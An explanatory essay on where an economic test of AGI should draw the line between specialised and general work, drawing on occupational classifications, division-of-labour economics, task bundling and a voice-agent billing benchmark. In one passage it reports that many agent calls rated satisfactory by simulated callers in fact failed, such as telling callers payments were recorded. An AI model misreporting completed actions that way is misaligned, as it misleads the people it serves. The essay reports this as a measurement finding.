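# Specialised and general work: where an economic test of artificial general intelligence should draw the line

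## What an economic AGI test asks, and why specialised jobs complicate it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the range of things people can do, unlike a single-purpose program such as a chess engine. Researchers and companies disagree about where the line between the two falls. Under an economic AGI test, a system counts as general if it can do the work employers pay people to do. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed such an "employment test" in 2005, as quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*. OpenAI's charter, as reproduced in *Pathways to AGI* (2026), reserves the term AGI for systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

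Most people, however, earn their pay in one specialised job. A clerk might answer the billing line of an electricity company, where one caller disputes a charge, another wants to pay by card, and a third needs more time and would also like to stop receiving paper bills. Suppose an AI system takes over the line and handles it as well as the clerk did. It now does a person's whole job, but few people would call it general, even though most would say that the clerk who did the same work has general intelligence.

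Companies are already moving AI into jobs like this one. *A health insurance agency's journey from pilot to full-time voice AI agent* (Vartabedian, 2026) describes how the American insurance agency eHealth, which had struggled with call volume during Medicare enrolment, took a voice agent from pilot to full-time use. The British telecoms firm Virgin Media O2 has been more cautious. Its agent takes selected broadband fault calls, a small share of the total, and customers can still reach a human adviser (EconoTimes, *Virgin Media O2 Begins Gradual AI Voice Agent Rollout for Broadband Calls*).

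Current systems also can't handle every call. In *VAmoS Part Deux*, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen voice systems on 100 simulated calls to a utility's billing line, three times each, and the best system completed 44.7%. The team chose difficult calls with two to four requests each; during development, a reference agent completed 94 of 112 single-request calls. A system that can replace the billing clerk may therefore still be some way off. But the puzzle would remain even if a system completed all 100 calls, because it would still do only one job.

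People want an economic test because "AGI" has become hard to define. When OpenAI released its Astra model on 3 September 2026, the company said that AGI may have arrived or become imminent. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems lack essential faculties. Work at least produces results that people can inspect, such as a corrected bill or a reconciled account. Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that the best defence of economic definitions is that they tie an abstract debate to a measurable social consequence. The AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) writes in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* that companies claim to be close to AGI by setting a low bar, which misleads students choosing what to study and executives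 deciding where to invest.

Aguilera Briones also sets out a serious objection, which is that economic value is not a property of a mind. A system can displace a worker because it is cheap and runs at scale, without matching any of the worker's thinking, and it can match human thought in areas where nobody hires. For this reason, *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead measures systems against the cognitive abilities that well-educated individuals often have, and deliberately leaves out specialised economic know-how. The objection is strong for a reader who wants to know about minds, but it matters less for one who wants to know which work AI can take over. That second reader still has a problem, because an economic test depends on how employers have divided work into jobs, and they have mostly made those jobs narrow.

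### Task, job, occupation and shift

Much of the confusion comes from using "job" for several different things. A task is a piece of work with a recognisable output, such as reconciling an account or answering a billing query. Jobs and occupations are larger units, and the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, maintains an international standard for them for use in labour statistics. The ILO's *Resolution Concerning Updating the International Standard Classification of Occupations* (2007) set out the current version, ISCO-08. It defines a job as all the work one person does, or is supposed to do, in a given position, whether for an employer or in self-employment, and an occupation as a group of jobs whose main tasks are closely similar. ISCO-08 sorts jobs into ten major groups, with three finer levels below them, according to the level of skill a competent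 worker needs and the field the skill belongs to. For example, the clerical group includes customer services clerks, who are divided into one group for tellers and money collectors and another for client information workers.

Under the resolution, ISCO classifies jobs and links people to occupations only loosely, through their main current job, a second job or a previous one. This matters for the billing puzzle because the clerk on the billing line may be a former bookkeeper who drives a taxi at weekends, and the clerk's job description includes neither of those occupations.

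O\*NET, the United States government's database of occupations, lists thirteen tasks for customer service representatives, the occupation that includes the billing clerk. They include taking orders, keeping records of each contact, working out charges, adjusting bills, passing unresolved grievances to another department and soliciting sales. They also include finding the cause of a complaint, such as extreme weather that could push up a utility bill, which closely fits the billing clerk example. About 2.8 million people in the United States worked in the occupation in 2024, and the median wage in 2025 was $44,770.

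No single representative is likely to do all thirteen tasks. A representative at an electricity company, for example, has little reason to check whether an insurance policy covers a loss or to prepare invoices for returned goods, which are both on the list. The entry describes an occupation, so it combines the tasks of many different jobs. Doing all of them would require wider abilities than the typical worker in the occupation uses, and a system might replace the electricity company's representatives even if it could do only the tasks they do.

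A list of tasks also leaves out how the work arrives. A shift is one continuous stretch of a worker's paid time, usually a day, with whatever mix of tasks it brings. An agent that succeeds at separate tasks may still fail when they come together. In the tests by Meyer and colleagues, completion fell from 56.3% on calls with two requests to 34.9% with three and 23.8% with four. These were different groups of calls, so the figures do not isolate the effect of one more request. The transcripts do suggest that extra requests can cause failures, since agents sometimes failed to carry out an action the caller had just confirmed because the caller had moved on to the next thing. Completion also varied with conditions. Across all fourteen systems, it was 38.7% on a quiet line and 8.6% with a television playing in the caller's room.

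The rest of this discussion covers only white-collar work that a person can do at a computer. Ng sets the same limit for his proposed test, in which the human or machine has a computer with internet access, a browser and video-call software, like a remote worker without a webcam. This limit excludes robotics, since a system might understand plumbing perfectly but lack the hands to do it. Computer work falls mainly in four of ISCO's ten major groups (managers, professionals, technicians and clerical workers), so the limit also excludes almost all farming, craft work, machine operation and cleaning. A system that passed such a test would have shown generality only across office work.

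### How varied one shift is, and how many shifts one system can work

The question "Is this system general or narrow?" conflates two quantities. Within-job breadth is how varied the tasks are within one job. Cross-job breadth is how many different jobs one worker or system can do now. The imagined billing system could handle every unusual request that reaches the line and still have no cross-job breadth. It might fail if moved to a payroll office. Another system might do the jobs of a data-entry clerk, a transcriptionist and a proofreader, though none of these jobs involves much variety.

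How well the system does each job is another separate question. Musser gives the example of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

The range of work within a job is easy to misjudge from outside. Customer service seems to be more varied than it looks, although O\*NET's respondents partly agree that it is repetitive: 63% rated repeating the same tasks as extremely important to the job, and the most common answer on freedom to make decisions was "limited freedom". *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 647 customer service workers on Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping platform, over 680,676 chats in August 2024. These workers followed decision trees with set responses for common situations. This is highly standardised for office work, yet Alibaba judged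 fewer than one chat in ten standard enough for its AI agent to take on.

That figure needs some care because it reflects what a 2024 system could handle as well as how varied the chats were. A simpler chatbot had also dealt with some inquiries before they reached a person. When software handles the easy cases, the work left for people becomes more varied, although the job title stays the same. How varied a job is therefore depends partly on what the employer has already automated.

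When people call the billing clerk generally intelligent, they usually mean, more or less, that the clerk could learn to do something else, which neither quantity measures. Learnable breadth is how many different jobs a worker or system could do after a stated amount of training. O\*NET puts customer service in a band of occupations where on-the-job training lasts from a few days to a year, so even the human clerk could not do the job on arrival. Ng's test includes training, so a judge might train the candidate as a call centre operator before asking it to take calls.

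Existing definitions of AGI also differ on whether a system must be able to do tasks out of the box or be able to learn them. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts the definitions by this distinction and by the range of tasks they cover, from any task at all to only the important ones that humans can do. The paper also argues that people are not general, because evolution fitted them to a limited set of problems, and that even the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since an ordinary computer plays far better. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that a brain can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

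The argument is much weaker for an economic test, because human blind spots hardly matter outside the work that people already do for pay. But employers will not allow the open-ended training that "given enough time" assumes. A claim about the range of jobs that can be learned means little without a stated amount of training, because a week and ten years would give very different lists of jobs.

### The choices a test must make

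A phrase such as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves several decisions unstated. Aguilera Briones names three: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. A test based on paid work involves at least six. The definition used in a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), settles most of them in one sentence. The survey asked when machines would "collectively" be able to perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median human paid to do each one.

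| Choice | What it means for the billing system | Answer in Zhang and colleagues' definition |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tested | One query, one call, a full shift or the whole job | The task |
| Range of jobs | Billing, all customer service or all computer work | All economically relevant tasks |
| Human comparison | A trainee, a typical clerk or the best on the floor | The median human paid for the task |
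| Training allowed | How far engineers may prepare the system for this employer | Not specified |
| What counts as one system | One model, or a different one for each job | Machines taken together |
| Pass rule | Every job, most jobs or an average | Better than the human on more than 90% of tasks |

Asking about occupations instead of tasks can move a forecast by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked researchers when machines would outperform people at every task and when machines could fully automate every occupation. The even-odds date for occupations was 2116, about 70 years later than the date for tasks. The two dates ought to be close together, since an occupation consists of tasks. The forecasts are old by now, and the two questions differed in other wording too, but respondents plainly did not treat an occupation as equivalent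 to the tasks in it.

Comparing an AI with a human requires deciding what counts as good work, and different measures can give different results. In the Taobao experiment, Wang and colleagues found that the AI agent shortened chats but substantially lowered customers' ratings of the chats it was allowed to take. Ratings can also mislead. In the billing benchmark, simulated callers said they were satisfied on 2,072 calls, but 54.2% of those calls failed the check on what the agent had said and done. A caller who is told that a payment has been recorded can't see whether it was.

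"One system" may be the hardest term to define. Six of the fourteen billing agents used the same language model, but their completion rates ranged from 17.3% to 36.4% because the speech software and other components around the model differed. Depending on the definition, these agents could count as six systems or one. At Taobao, a human worker supervised every chat the AI handled and took over when it ran into trouble, so a tester would have to decide whether the worker is part of the system.

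The billing benchmark's pass rule required an agent to meet three conditions on each call: keep account details closed until the caller had proved their identity, make exactly the right changes to the account, and do whatever else the request involved, such as quoting a figure correctly. Agents met the security condition on 99.0% of calls, the account-change condition on 54.8%, and all three conditions on 29.1%.

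## Why work is divided, and which tasks stay together in one job

An economic test relies on the way employers have divided work into jobs, so it matters why they divided it that way. Adam Smith gave the classic explanation in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). In the pin workshop he described, one worker drew out the wire, another straightened it and another cut it. Ten people made about 48,000 pins a day, while Smith doubted that one untrained person working alone could make twenty a day. The gain came from practice, not having to switch between operations, and the machines people invent when they concentrate on one thing.

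Smith also thought that the size of the market limits how far work can be divided, since a village can't keep a full-time wire-straightener busy. Garicano and Hubbard found in *Managerial Leverage is Limited by the Extent of the Market*, using 1992 census data on thousands of law offices, that individual lawyers' knowledge becomes narrower as the market grows. But market size can't be the whole explanation, because most paediatricians in a large city treat all sorts of childhood illnesses, even though the city probably has enough sick children to occupy a specialist in many of them.

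Becker and Murphy (1994) argue in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* that coordination costs usually limit how finely work is divided before market size does. These costs are the time, errors and conflicts of interest that arise when several workers divide up the work. For example, parents often don't know what is wrong with a child, so if every paediatrician specialised in one disease, parents would have to visit several to find out. Specialists do exist for childhood cancer and liver disease, where a doctor needs so much knowledge that the extra visits are worth it.

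### How finely to divide the work

Becker and Murphy's model, which first appeared in 1992, makes this trade-off exact. Suppose a product takes a very large number of tasks, and leaving any of them undone ruins it. A team of n people shares the tasks out equally, so each person does 1/n of them and divides their time between acquiring the skills and doing the work. Someone with fewer tasks can put more time into each skill, so output per person, B, rises with the size of the team:

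B = A Hᵞ nᶿ

H is general knowledge, γ and θ are positive numbers that describe how much general knowledge and specialised practice pay off, and A is a constant. If nothing else mattered, everyone in the market would join one enormous team. But coordination cost per person, C, also rises with n. People slack off when their share of the output is small, they hold out for more when others depend on them, and they misunderstand each other. Each person is left with B − C, which is largest where

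∂B/∂n = ∂C/∂n

A team stops gaining from growth when making it slightly larger adds as much to each person's coordination costs as to their output. Smith's limit, the size of the market, applies only if the market has too few people to form a team that large.

As an invented example, suppose each person in a team of n produces 12√n units of output, minus 2 units for every other member because of the time spent coordinating.

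| People in the team | Output per person | Coordination cost per person | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 4 | 24 | 6 | 18 |
| 9 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 16 | 48 | 30 | 18 |
| 25 | 60 | 48 | 12 |

The best team has nine people, because the marginal gain, 6/√n, equals the marginal cost of 2 when n is 9. Each person in a team of 25 produces far more than someone working alone, but coordination uses up the whole gain. If coordination cost half as much, the best team would have 36 people, each with a quarter as many tasks. An increase in general knowledge also makes jobs narrower. If it raised the 12 to 16, the best team would have 16 people. Becker and Murphy use this effect to explain the growth of medical specialties. Probably no more than 15% of physicians specialised in the nineteenth century, against more than 75% in the United States when they wrote.

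Two features of the model matter for an economic AGI test. Becker and Murphy assume that all workers start out the same and become different by specialising, so we can infer little from a narrow job about what its holder could have learned instead. They also attribute the gain from specialising to the limited time each person has to practise. That reason applies less to software, since a company can train a system once and run many copies. Employers have made jobs narrow to suit people, and an AI system doing one of these jobs may benefit little from that narrowness.

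### Passing on the exceptions

A narrow job usually depends on colleagues who deal with whatever falls outside it. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, considers firms that find it difficult to match each problem with someone who can solve it. The natural solution is for front-line workers to learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the rarer or harder ones to specialists. Front-line workers are generalists in that they take whatever comes in, but they only need to know how to solve the common or easy problems. Garicano and Hubbard, in *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, estimate that this arrangement raises output in American legal services by at least 30%.

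The billing clerk works this way, passing unresolved grievances to another department. Suppose the clerk settles 95 of every 100 calls and passes on the other five. A tester who gives an AI system all 100 calls and forbids it to pass any on sets a harder job than the clerk's. But a tester who lets the system pass on as many as it likes might approve one that keeps only the 40 easiest. A fair test limits the system to a rate close to the clerk's and also checks which calls it passes on, because a worker who doesn't notice that a problem is too hard will do more damage than one who asks for help too often.

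### Weak and strong bundles

Becker and Murphy keep the mathematics simple by treating all tasks as equally easy to separate. But some task bundles, the economists' term for the tasks that make up one job, cost much more to split than others. An electricity company could easily give bill printing to one worker and complaints to another, but it would have more trouble giving one worker the first half of every complaint and another the second half.

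Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, apply this to AI with a model of a two-task job. AI can either assist a human who still does both tasks, or do one task alone and leave the other to the human. In a weak bundle, separating the tasks costs little, so AI takes one and the human job becomes narrower. These workers start to lose out once lower prices no longer lead customers to buy much more. In a strong bundle, neither task can be reassigned without the other, so AI improves the work but the human stays. An AI system could therefore be equally good at a task in both kinds of job but replace the worker in only one.

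Garicano gives examples in *The task is not the job*, an article in the newsletter Silicon Continent. Searching for flights and issuing tickets were easy to separate from the rest of a travel agent's work, and US employment of travel agents is now more than 60% below its peak in the dot-com years. The remaining agents moved into planning expensive trips, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Government forecasters expect the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks to fall by 6% over the decade to 2034. They expect the number of accountants and auditors, who interpret the law for a client and sign the accounts, to grow by 5%.

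The idea of a strong bundle is useful only if someone can recognise one before knowing whether the job survives, and Garicano suggests three signs. One is unpredictable demand, where nobody can tell at the start which tasks a customer will need. For example, a routine call about a software bug may reveal a much more serious problem with the account. At a Chinese customer service firm that has used its own specialised model for two years, a senior manager told Garicano's co-author Yanhui Wu that separating the delicate work from the routine would mean constantly switching between AI and humans, and that "the coordination cost would be too high".

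Another sign that tasks belong in one job is that doing one makes a worker better at the next. A radiologist who has spoken to the patient and read the clinical record will read the scan better than one who sees only the image. Tasks also stay together when nobody could otherwise tell who was responsible for a bad result. If AI drafts a document and a human signs it, a client who suffers a loss needs to know who is liable.

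For a test of ability, liability differs from the other reasons for keeping tasks together. Unpredictable calls and knowledge carried over from one task to the next make the work harder, so a system that copes with them has shown some ability. Liability depends on courts, insurers and professional bodies. A system might do everything an auditor does and still have no legal power to sign the audit report, and it would be odd to call it less general for that reason.

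### What a handoff costs

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, show how an employer might decide which tasks to divide between two jobs. They treat production as a sequence in which work passes from one worker to the next. A worker who does several tasks needs the skills for all of them, and the employer pays for all those skills even while the worker is using only one. Splitting the job avoids this expense but adds a handoff, in which one worker has to explain what they have done and the next has to understand it. In their example, a professor wipes the board during a lecture. A lower-paid worker could do it, but finding and instructing one would take more of the professor's time than the wiping does.

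In their model, the cost of a job is its total skill multiplied by its total time, including any handoff at the end. One example has three tasks:

| Task | Skill needed | Time | Time to hand over afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Third | 2 | 2 | none |

If handoffs took no time, three specialists would be cheapest, at a cost of 9. With handoffs, three specialists cost 18.5 and one generalist costs 30. The cheapest arrangement, at 18, gives the first two tasks to one worker and the third to another. The first task is slow to hand over, so it stays with the second, even though the two need different skills. This arrangement saves only 0.5 over full specialisation, so a slightly quicker handoff would reverse the result. Small differences in how long it takes to write a good note to a colleague can therefore change the boundaries of a job.

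### Why a list of tasks understates a job

Suppose a job consists of 20 steps, each too small to count as a task of its own, and a system does each step correctly 98% of the time. If every step has to be right and failures are independent, the system gets the whole job right only about 67% of the time (0.98^20), even though it looks almost perfect when steps are scored separately. To get the whole job right 98% of the time, it would need to succeed at about 99.9% of individual steps.

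Independence is a strong assumption, because it means that failure at one step makes failure at another neither more nor less likely. In real work, one difficult case often causes errors at several steps, as when an illegible invoice leads to a wrong entry, a wrong total and a wrong payment. With 98% success at each step, the system could get anywhere from 60% of jobs right, if every failure fell on a different case, to 98%, if the same 2% of cases failed at every step.

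Even that range assumes that the system does each step as well in sequence as it did alone. Someone testing a single step normally supplies clean inputs, but a system halfway through a job has to work from its own earlier output and remember what has happened. The billing-line tests by Meyer and colleagues suggest that this difference can matter. If success on each request were independent of the others, the agents' results on calls with two requests would imply a success rate of about 75% per request. At that rate, they should have completed 42% of calls with three requests and 32% of calls with four, but they fell seven or eight percentage points short of both figures. The shortfall is only a hint, but it is what one would expect if requests interfere with each other.

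But people also make mistakes, and jobs get done because someone notices and corrects them. Suppose a check after each step catches half of the errors, and the system then gets one more try with the same 98% chance of success. The whole job now comes out right 81% of the time instead of 67%. This rises to 95% if the check catches nine errors in ten, and 99% if it catches all of them. These figures assume that the second try is independent of the first, which is optimistic for a system that misreads the same invoice in the same way each time. Some steps also allow no second try. A clerk can correct a ledger before anyone sees it, but can't easily recall a payment or take back what a customer has heard.

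Checking can also make AI useful at a job even if it often fails at individual steps. Demirer and colleagues describe a chain, in which AI does several steps in a row and a person checks only the final result, sending the AI back to the start until the result is right. In one example, a person needs 25 units of time for the first step, 6 for the second and 8 for the third, while the AI succeeds at them 95%, 30% and 90% of the time. Checking the first step takes as long as doing it. If the employer considers each step separately, a person does the first two and the AI does the third, which takes an expected 35.4 units in total. In a chain, the AI gets all three steps right about a quarter of the time, so it needs about four attempts on average. Each check of the final result takes only 4 units, so the whole chain takes an expected 15.6. The AI therefore does the second step, even though it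 fails at it 70% of the time, because a person can check the final result so quickly.

The example assumes that the checker never misses an error and that attempts require no work except checking, but there is some evidence of the same pattern in real use. Demirer and colleagues combined O\*NET's tasks with records of what people use the AI model Claude for, and found that the tasks people give to AI tend to be next to each other in a workflow. Similar steps were also more likely to go to AI in workflows where AI did the neighbouring ones. O\*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so the researchers had a language model supply it, but they found the same clustering in business processes that practitioners had put in order. An earlier version of their paper contrasts lecturing, where a teacher can hand over a whole block of preparation, with tutoring, where preparation is mixed with quick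 exchanges with the student.

A list of tasks can therefore mislead in both directions. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of attempts to score each occupation's exposure to AI, concludes that scores which treat tasks as independent will be systematically wrong about which jobs are at risk. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) conclude more specifically in *O-Ring Automation* that adding up the risk to each task overstates how many workers AI will displace when the tasks depend on each other.

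### Which jobs a tester can take apart

A tester can therefore examine the tasks in a weak bundle one at a time. If an employer can cheaply give ledger entries to one worker and invoices to another, a system that handles ledger entries well can take them over regardless of who handles the invoices. Single-task benchmarks are a reasonable guide for weak bundles. One sign of a weak bundle is that customers already buy its pieces separately, as they do with transcription and translation.

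When tasks are strongly bundled into one job, the test should cover the whole job, and the reasons for the bundling indicate what to include. Where demand is unpredictable, the system shouldn't know in advance which task is coming. Where one task informs another, the same system should do both and carry over what it learns. The score should depend on the final result, and the system should have the same chances to check and correct its work as a human worker. If a person does the checking, the test measures a team, and the tester should report how much time that person spent.

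Radiology is the usual example of a strong bundle. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warned that AI would displace radiologists. According to Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), a summary of a talk by Garicano, radiology is now among the highest-paid medical specialties and is hiring at record levels. A test made up of scans would leave out most of the job, because radiologists also talk to patients, consult surgeons and decide hard cases. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Garicano said that radiologists spend only about 30% of their time looking at images.

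Testing each task separately would also leave out how the tasks fit together. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes CheXpert, a system that reads chest X-rays. When two doctors disagree about a diagnosis, they can discuss it, and one may point out something the other missed, or they may arrive at a third answer. A radiologist who disagreed with CheXpert could only accept its answer or ignore it. CheXpert could read X-rays without being able to do the job of a colleague who reads them, and a test on separate images would not have revealed the difference.

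Still, the survival of radiologists is weaker evidence for strong bundles than it looks. They might also have kept their jobs because the software wasn't good enough, the law requires a doctor's signature, or demand for scans grew. *radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that several features of the field make it a poor guide to work in general. It also argues that AI can outperform doctors at bedside manner, which supposedly helps keep the bundle with human workers. If so, a system that reads scans, talks to patients and discusses hard cases could take over the whole bundle. Strong bundles protect workers much less from software that does all of their tasks, which a test of generality is meant to detect, than from software that does only one.

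### When employers redraw the job

A more basic objection is that the way tasks are bundled into jobs today reflects today's coordination costs. Employers designed these bundles for people, who forget things, work limited hours and need time to explain what they have done. Employers who use AI may bundle tasks differently, and a test built around the old jobs would then measure how well a system fits an arrangement that no longer exists.

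*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) sets out when AI should make jobs narrower or broader. In this model, a job's wage depends on its most expert task, so an employer who adds easier tasks to the job pays an expert's wage for them. Splitting the tasks between workers avoids this, but each worker then has to reconstruct what the previous one did. A machine with a standardised interface tends to split a job. Transcription software might be an example, since anyone can put a recording in and take the text out. A machine that works well only for someone who knows the background tends to widen the job, as a drafting tool might if it needs instructions from a person who knows the client. AI can also change jobs without automating anything, by reducing how much context people lose when work changes hands.

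In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans imagines a hospital where AI has begun to read radiology images. The hospital might combine talking to other doctors and overseeing the AI in one broad role, or give these tasks to two specialists. Demirer and colleagues likewise decline to predict whether jobs will become broader. AI reduces the skill and time a task takes, which makes it easier to combine tasks, but it also makes handoffs easier, which favours splitting them.

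Garicano sees falling coordination costs as the real threat to workers, because they would turn strong bundles into weak ones and strip jobs of most of their tasks. The economist Noah Smith expects jobs to become broader, at least for a while. He argues in Noahpinion's *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses* that AI's strengths and weaknesses change too fast for companies to know which specialists to hire, so they will want generalists who can fill the gaps, like the Japanese office workers who rotate between departments.

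There is little direct evidence so far. The best comes from *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork of which tasks clients ask for together. It counted a pair of tasks as uncommon if the pair had appeared in fewer than 200 postings before generative AI. Uncommon pairs made up 8.4% of the pairs in AI-related postings, against 2.4% in others, and nearly all of them joined two tasks that were each familiar separately. But AI-related postings were hardly broader than the others, averaging 3.35 tasks against 3.19. The study shows that clients are already buying some combinations of work that a list of older jobs would miss, though not that AI caused the new combinations. Freelance projects are also much easier to redesign than permanent jobs.

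How much it matters that an agent can handle mixed requests depends on what the test is for. Suppose an electricity company replaces its billing phone line with an online form that accepts one request at a time. An agent that gets lost in a call with four requests might handle the form well, and the company could then do without the clerk who took the calls. Someone forecasting employment would count that as replacement, and a test based on the old calls would have missed it. But it is much weaker evidence that the agent is general, because the company has removed the variety that made the clerk's job hard. A test of generality should therefore use the job as people did it before the redesign, and give the date of the job description.

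## Measuring how varied a single shift is

A tester who has chosen a job still needs to know how varied its work is. Four things are worth measuring: the number of tasks in a shift, how evenly the worker's time is spread across them, how different the skills they need are, and the share of cases that no routine covers. A shift often scores high on one measure and low on another. Someone who enters invoices all day, apart from a few minutes each on ordering stationery, booking a room and sorting the post, has four tasks but very little variety.

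A simple count also depends on what one counts. OpenStax's textbook chapter *What do managers do to help organizations achieve top performance?* reports that managers in a study by Sproull did 58 activities a day, averaging nine minutes each. A billing agent who takes 58 calls has also done 58 activities, so the number of activities alone doesn't show how varied a shift is.

### Time spent on each task

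It is better to weight each task by the time it takes. If s is one task's share of the shift, the effective number of tasks is

1/Σs²

where Σ means adding up the squares for all the tasks. Imagine looking in on the worker at two random moments. Σs² is the chance of finding the same task both times. If that chance is one in four, the shift is as varied as one with four equal tasks. Economists use the same sum to measure how far a few firms dominate a market.

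Here are three invented shifts:

| Shift | Share of time on each task | Σs² | Effective number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing-call agent | Calls 85%, call records 10%, written complaints 5% | 0.735 | 1.4 |
| Claims examiner | Assessing claims 40%, checking policies 25%, phoning claimants 15%, writing decisions 10%, reviewing suspected fraud 10% | 0.265 | 3.8 |
| Office manager | Ten tasks at 10% each, from payroll queries to supplier contracts | 0.100 | 10 |

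Most people would expect this ranking, and the small tasks no longer count for much. But the measure has a serious flaw. Suppose someone sorts the agent's calls into five equally common kinds: disputed charges, payments, late-payment requests, meter readings and house moves. Each kind now takes 17% of the shift, so Σs² falls to 5 × 0.17² + 0.10² + 0.05² = 0.157, and the effective number rises from 1.4 to 6.4. The agent now appears to have a more varied job than the claims examiner, even though the calls are the same.

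Conversely, filing all ten of the office manager's tasks under "administration" cuts the score from 10 to 1. A company could make its call-handling system look general just by writing a longer list of tasks.

### How different the tasks are

The five kinds of call shouldn't count as five separate tasks because an agent who can handle one kind can nearly handle the others. We can build this into the measure by giving each pair of tasks a distance, d, from 0 if they need exactly the same skills to 1 if they have no skills in common. The distance-weighted breadth of a shift is then

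1/(1 − Q), where Q = Σ sᵢsⱼdᵢⱼ

The sum runs over every pair of tasks i and j, counting each pair in both orders. Q is the average distance between what the worker is doing at two random moments. If the distance between any two different tasks is 1, the formula again gives the effective number of tasks.

Suppose the agent's three original tasks are at distance 1 from each other, and the five kinds of call are 0.1 apart. Sorting the calls into five kinds now raises the score from 1.4 to 1.5, instead of to 6.4. Sorting them into fifty kinds would still leave it at about 1.5, as long as no two kinds were more than 0.1 apart. The length of the tester's list now matters little.

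But the tester does have to worry about the distances. If the five kinds of call were 0.5 apart, the agent would score 2.2. The effect is much larger for jobs with many tasks, as the three shifts show when every pair of tasks within a shift is the same distance apart:

| Shift | Distance 1 | Distance 0.8 | Distance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing-call agent | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Claims examiner | 3.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
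| Office manager | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 |

The order stays the same, but the office manager's score falls from about seven times the agent's to about one and a half times. If no two tasks are more than 0.5 apart, no job can score above 2, however many tasks it has. A cut-off of 3 therefore can't be interpreted until someone has fixed the distances between tasks.

One way to set the distances between tasks is to list the abilities each task requires. Martínez-Plumed, Tolan and colleagues (2020), in *Does AI Qualify for the Job?*, had researchers from several disciplines judge which of 14 cognitive abilities were absolutely necessary for each of 59 work tasks, then repeat the exercise to bring their answers closer together. They wanted to trace which AI research affects which occupations, but one could also use a table like theirs to calculate distances. Suppose a billing call needs auditory processing,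 comprehension, communication and emotional self-control, and a written complaint needs only the last three. The two tasks share three of the four abilities, so one could set the distance between them at 0.25.

This method misses differences in knowledge. Preparing a tax return and assessing an insurance claim might both require comprehension, quantitative reasoning and attention, which would put them at distance 0, even though few tax preparers could assess a claim without training.

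Another approach is to see which kinds of work people combine. *Specialization, Firms, and Markets* (Garicano and Hubbard, 2009) treats the mix of fields that non-specialist lawyers cover as a sign of how close those fields are. It cites a survey of 788 Chicago lawyers, in which those who did corporate law often did banking or tax law too. But nobody who spent at least 5% of their time on corporate law spent as much as 5% on property or environmental law. Clients' needs also affect which fields lawyers combine, but they are unlikely to explain this gap, since clients who need corporate law generally need property and environmental law too.

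Distances that suit people may not suit machines. In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers behind the list of 14 abilities, warns that lists drawn up from human data can merge abilities that happen to go together in people. The list of 14 separates two abilities if a system could conceivably master one and fail at the other. Chess and Go look similar to a human player, but computers took about twenty years longer to reach human level at Go. A billing clerk needs no extra training to take a call when a television is on in the caller's room, but the voice agents that Meyer and colleagues tested mostly failed under those conditions.

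For an economic AGI test, I would be tempting fate to let each side choose its own distances.

Human distances are better for describing a job because machine distances would change with every new model, making the job seem more or less varied even when the work stayed the same. The tester should publish the human distances before the test and show how much the result changes under other reasonable choices.

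### Cases no routine covers

Time and skill distance both miss the rare case that a worker can't settle by following the usual steps. Suppose a call agent takes 60 calls a shift and, on average, 3% of them need judgment, perhaps because a caller's late husband held the account and someone is still using his name. If an ordinary call takes 6 minutes and a hard one takes 30, the hard calls fill about 13% of the agent's time. Treating them as a separate task at distance 1 gives an effective number of only 1.3.

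Yet if these calls arrive independently, about 84% of shifts include at least one (1 − 0.97^60). A system that handled every ordinary call perfectly and failed on all the others would get 97% of calls right but complete only about one shift in six without a failure.

A tester could measure the share of such cases by giving a newcomer the employer's written procedures and counting the cases that the procedures don't settle. The result depends on how good the procedures are as well as on the work. Any call that the agent passes to a supervisor should count as a case the agent has to recognise but not resolve.

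### What studies of working days measured

These measures are harder to apply to real jobs, because most records of working days don't sort time by task. Mintzberg (1970), in *Structured Observation as a Method to Study Managerial Work*, followed five chief executives for a week each, 202 hours in all. They ran a consulting firm, a hospital, a school system, a consumer goods manufacturer and a technology company. Scheduled meetings took 59% of their time, desk work 22%, unscheduled meetings 10%, phone calls 6% and walks around the premises 3%.

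Those shares give an effective number of 2.4, which would make running a hospital less varied than examining insurance claims. The figure is so low because a scheduled meeting can involve almost any kind of work. To explain the method, Mintzberg uses a composite morning in which an executive has one scheduled meeting to present a plaque to a retiring employee and another to negotiate over a consulting firm's charges.

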